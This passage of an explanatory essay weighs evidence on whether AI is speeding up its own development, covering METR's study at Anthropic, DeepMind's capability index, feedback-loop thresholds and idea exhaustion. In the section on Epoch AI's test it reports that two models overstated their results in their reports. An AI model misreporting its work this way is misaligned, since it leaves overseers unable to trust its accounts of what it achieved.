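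3. So if a one-point improvement in AI makes research 15% more productive, that is just enough to produce the next point, and the loop sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4.4% a point. But they also think the gain from each point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

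The threshold also depends on *r*. It is 18% if *r* is 0.85 and 8% if *r* is 1.9, so a 9% gain would be enough at the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, roughly the ratio of 9 to 15, the follow-on gains are 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on, and the total is 2.5 times the original improvement. At half the threshold strength, the total is twice the original. Such a loop amplifies people's effort but cannot replace it, and if outside effort stopped growing, progress would slow again.

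Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with the parts of model development that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Some of these parts have limited room for improvement. Software that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it.

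### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff members.

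METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal capability index, had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

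METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup. This means the other sources of progress sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose half of each year's gain used to come from compute and half from better methods. If the total doubles and the part from compute stays the same, the part from methods triples.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate. In Epoch AI's data, they brought a one-time jump in performance and faster progress afterwards. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, some of Anthropic's doubling was a delayed version of what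 OpenAI had already gone through. But that change alone would not explain why AI's contribution has grown over the year.

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people using its most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

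Counting lines of code raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that an eightfold rise still implies that researchers were more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). He assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

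Several features of the study limit how far outsiders can rely on it:

- The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports that METR thinks it could exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
- The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. Without the newest of them, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times.
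- Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The redactions do not seem to have hidden a weaker result. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

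METR saw no evidence of shortages in ideas, compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Google DeepMind's index and Epoch AI's test

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result a few weeks earlier. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment. Chan and colleagues quote a company statement that Google uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, though how much varies by task.

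The two companies may simply differ. They measure ability with different private indices, and Anthropic may have relied on AI agents earlier or more heavily, in which case DeepMind may have been at a stage that Anthropic had recently left. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His statement suggests that the October report was already out of date or that the company had changed its mind about what counts.

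METR's researchers heard that even at Anthropic, people still led the research and AI made few contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would change. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested that kind of independence directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both fell far short of the human method, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

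These results are compatible with METR's. Agents can help researchers test good ideas much faster by writing the code, running the experiments and finding the bugs, but they may still be poor at coming up with the ideas. The pace of research can double this way, but it can't keep accelerating for long unless AI also takes over the work that people still do, because that work becomes the bottleneck. However, the Epoch AI test is a single task, and newer models have often passed tests that models failed the year before.

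### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is much more pessimistic than a comparison of 9% with 15%, which implies that the loop would have to be strengthened by a factor of less than two. In the terms that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean that the 16-point improvement in Claude had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. That range is not absurd, since technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's study suggests that the loop at Anthropic had become stronger by October, but probably not strong enough to run without more people and chips.

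Naam is also sceptical about how much companies can gain by running many agents in parallel. In the Jones model, the exponent λ represents the diminishing returns from adding researchers. A thousand times as many researchers produce about 180 times as many ideas if λ is 0.75, but only about 32 times as many if it is 0.5. Agents that run the same model may be especially likely to try the same things.

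Estimates of *r* already account for part of this objection, because researchers calculate *r* from what growing teams achieved, and any duplication among people lowers it. An *r* above 1 would be enough despite that duplication, unless AI agents duplicate each other's work more than people do. Chan and colleagues also expect each generation of AI researchers to be smarter, faster and more numerous. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

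Those researchers would still have to share chips. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 large experiments a month. A million AI researchers could propose far more, but the company could still run only 100. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs.

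Better judgment would also help, because the company would waste fewer of its 100 experiments. Anthropic compared its models' choices of what to do next in a research project with those of its own researchers. Claude made the better choice about half the time in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Sceptics think judgment is the hardest part of research to automate, though choosing between next steps is much easier than inventing a new method.

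Time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more and adding researchers does not shorten it. Developers can keep improving an existing model while they wait for the next one, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2025. Chan and colleagues don't know how far such improvements can go.

### Are breakthroughs using up their own successors?

Another worry is that AI research is running short of new ideas because so many people work on the same one. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally researchers spread their attention over keywords, using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed around 0.26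 for decades, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and more than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI.

The team then counted live ideas, treating a noun as live once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and as dead after three years without regular use. The number of live ideas grew after each breakthrough, levelled off and then fell. The fall was modest after AlexNet in 2012 and severe after the Transformer. After large language models, the fall appears to have begun while the field was still expanding, although Lu and colleagues call that result preliminary because they have only a few years of data. They found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold.

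Lu and colleagues argue that researchers make breakthroughs by combining ideas, including unfashionable ones. Neural networks were unfashionable for decades. If everyone joins the winning approach, nobody develops the ideas needed for the next one. In the Jones model, adding researchers always helps at least a little, but if Lu and colleagues are right, the last thousand of 100,000 people working on language models may add much less than a few hundred working on something else. This is a serious objection to the effort argument, because money and talent have gone overwhelmingly to one approach.

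The evidence for it is indirect. Nouns in abstracts show what researchers write about, not how much AI improves. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, which could partly explain a falling count of published ideas. Pretraining began improving again in 2026, after the period the data cover. By Lu and colleagues' own count, AI had three major breakthroughs in 14 years, and the Transformer and large language models both arrived after the ideas of an earlier wave had begun to decline. They concede that nobody can yet predict which line of research will start the next cycle.

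AI systems that do research could widen or narrow the range of ideas that get tried. They are cheap enough to run that they could test thousands of neglected ideas that no person would risk a career on. But they learn from the same papers as human researchers, and a company that used them all to improve its current models would narrow the search further.
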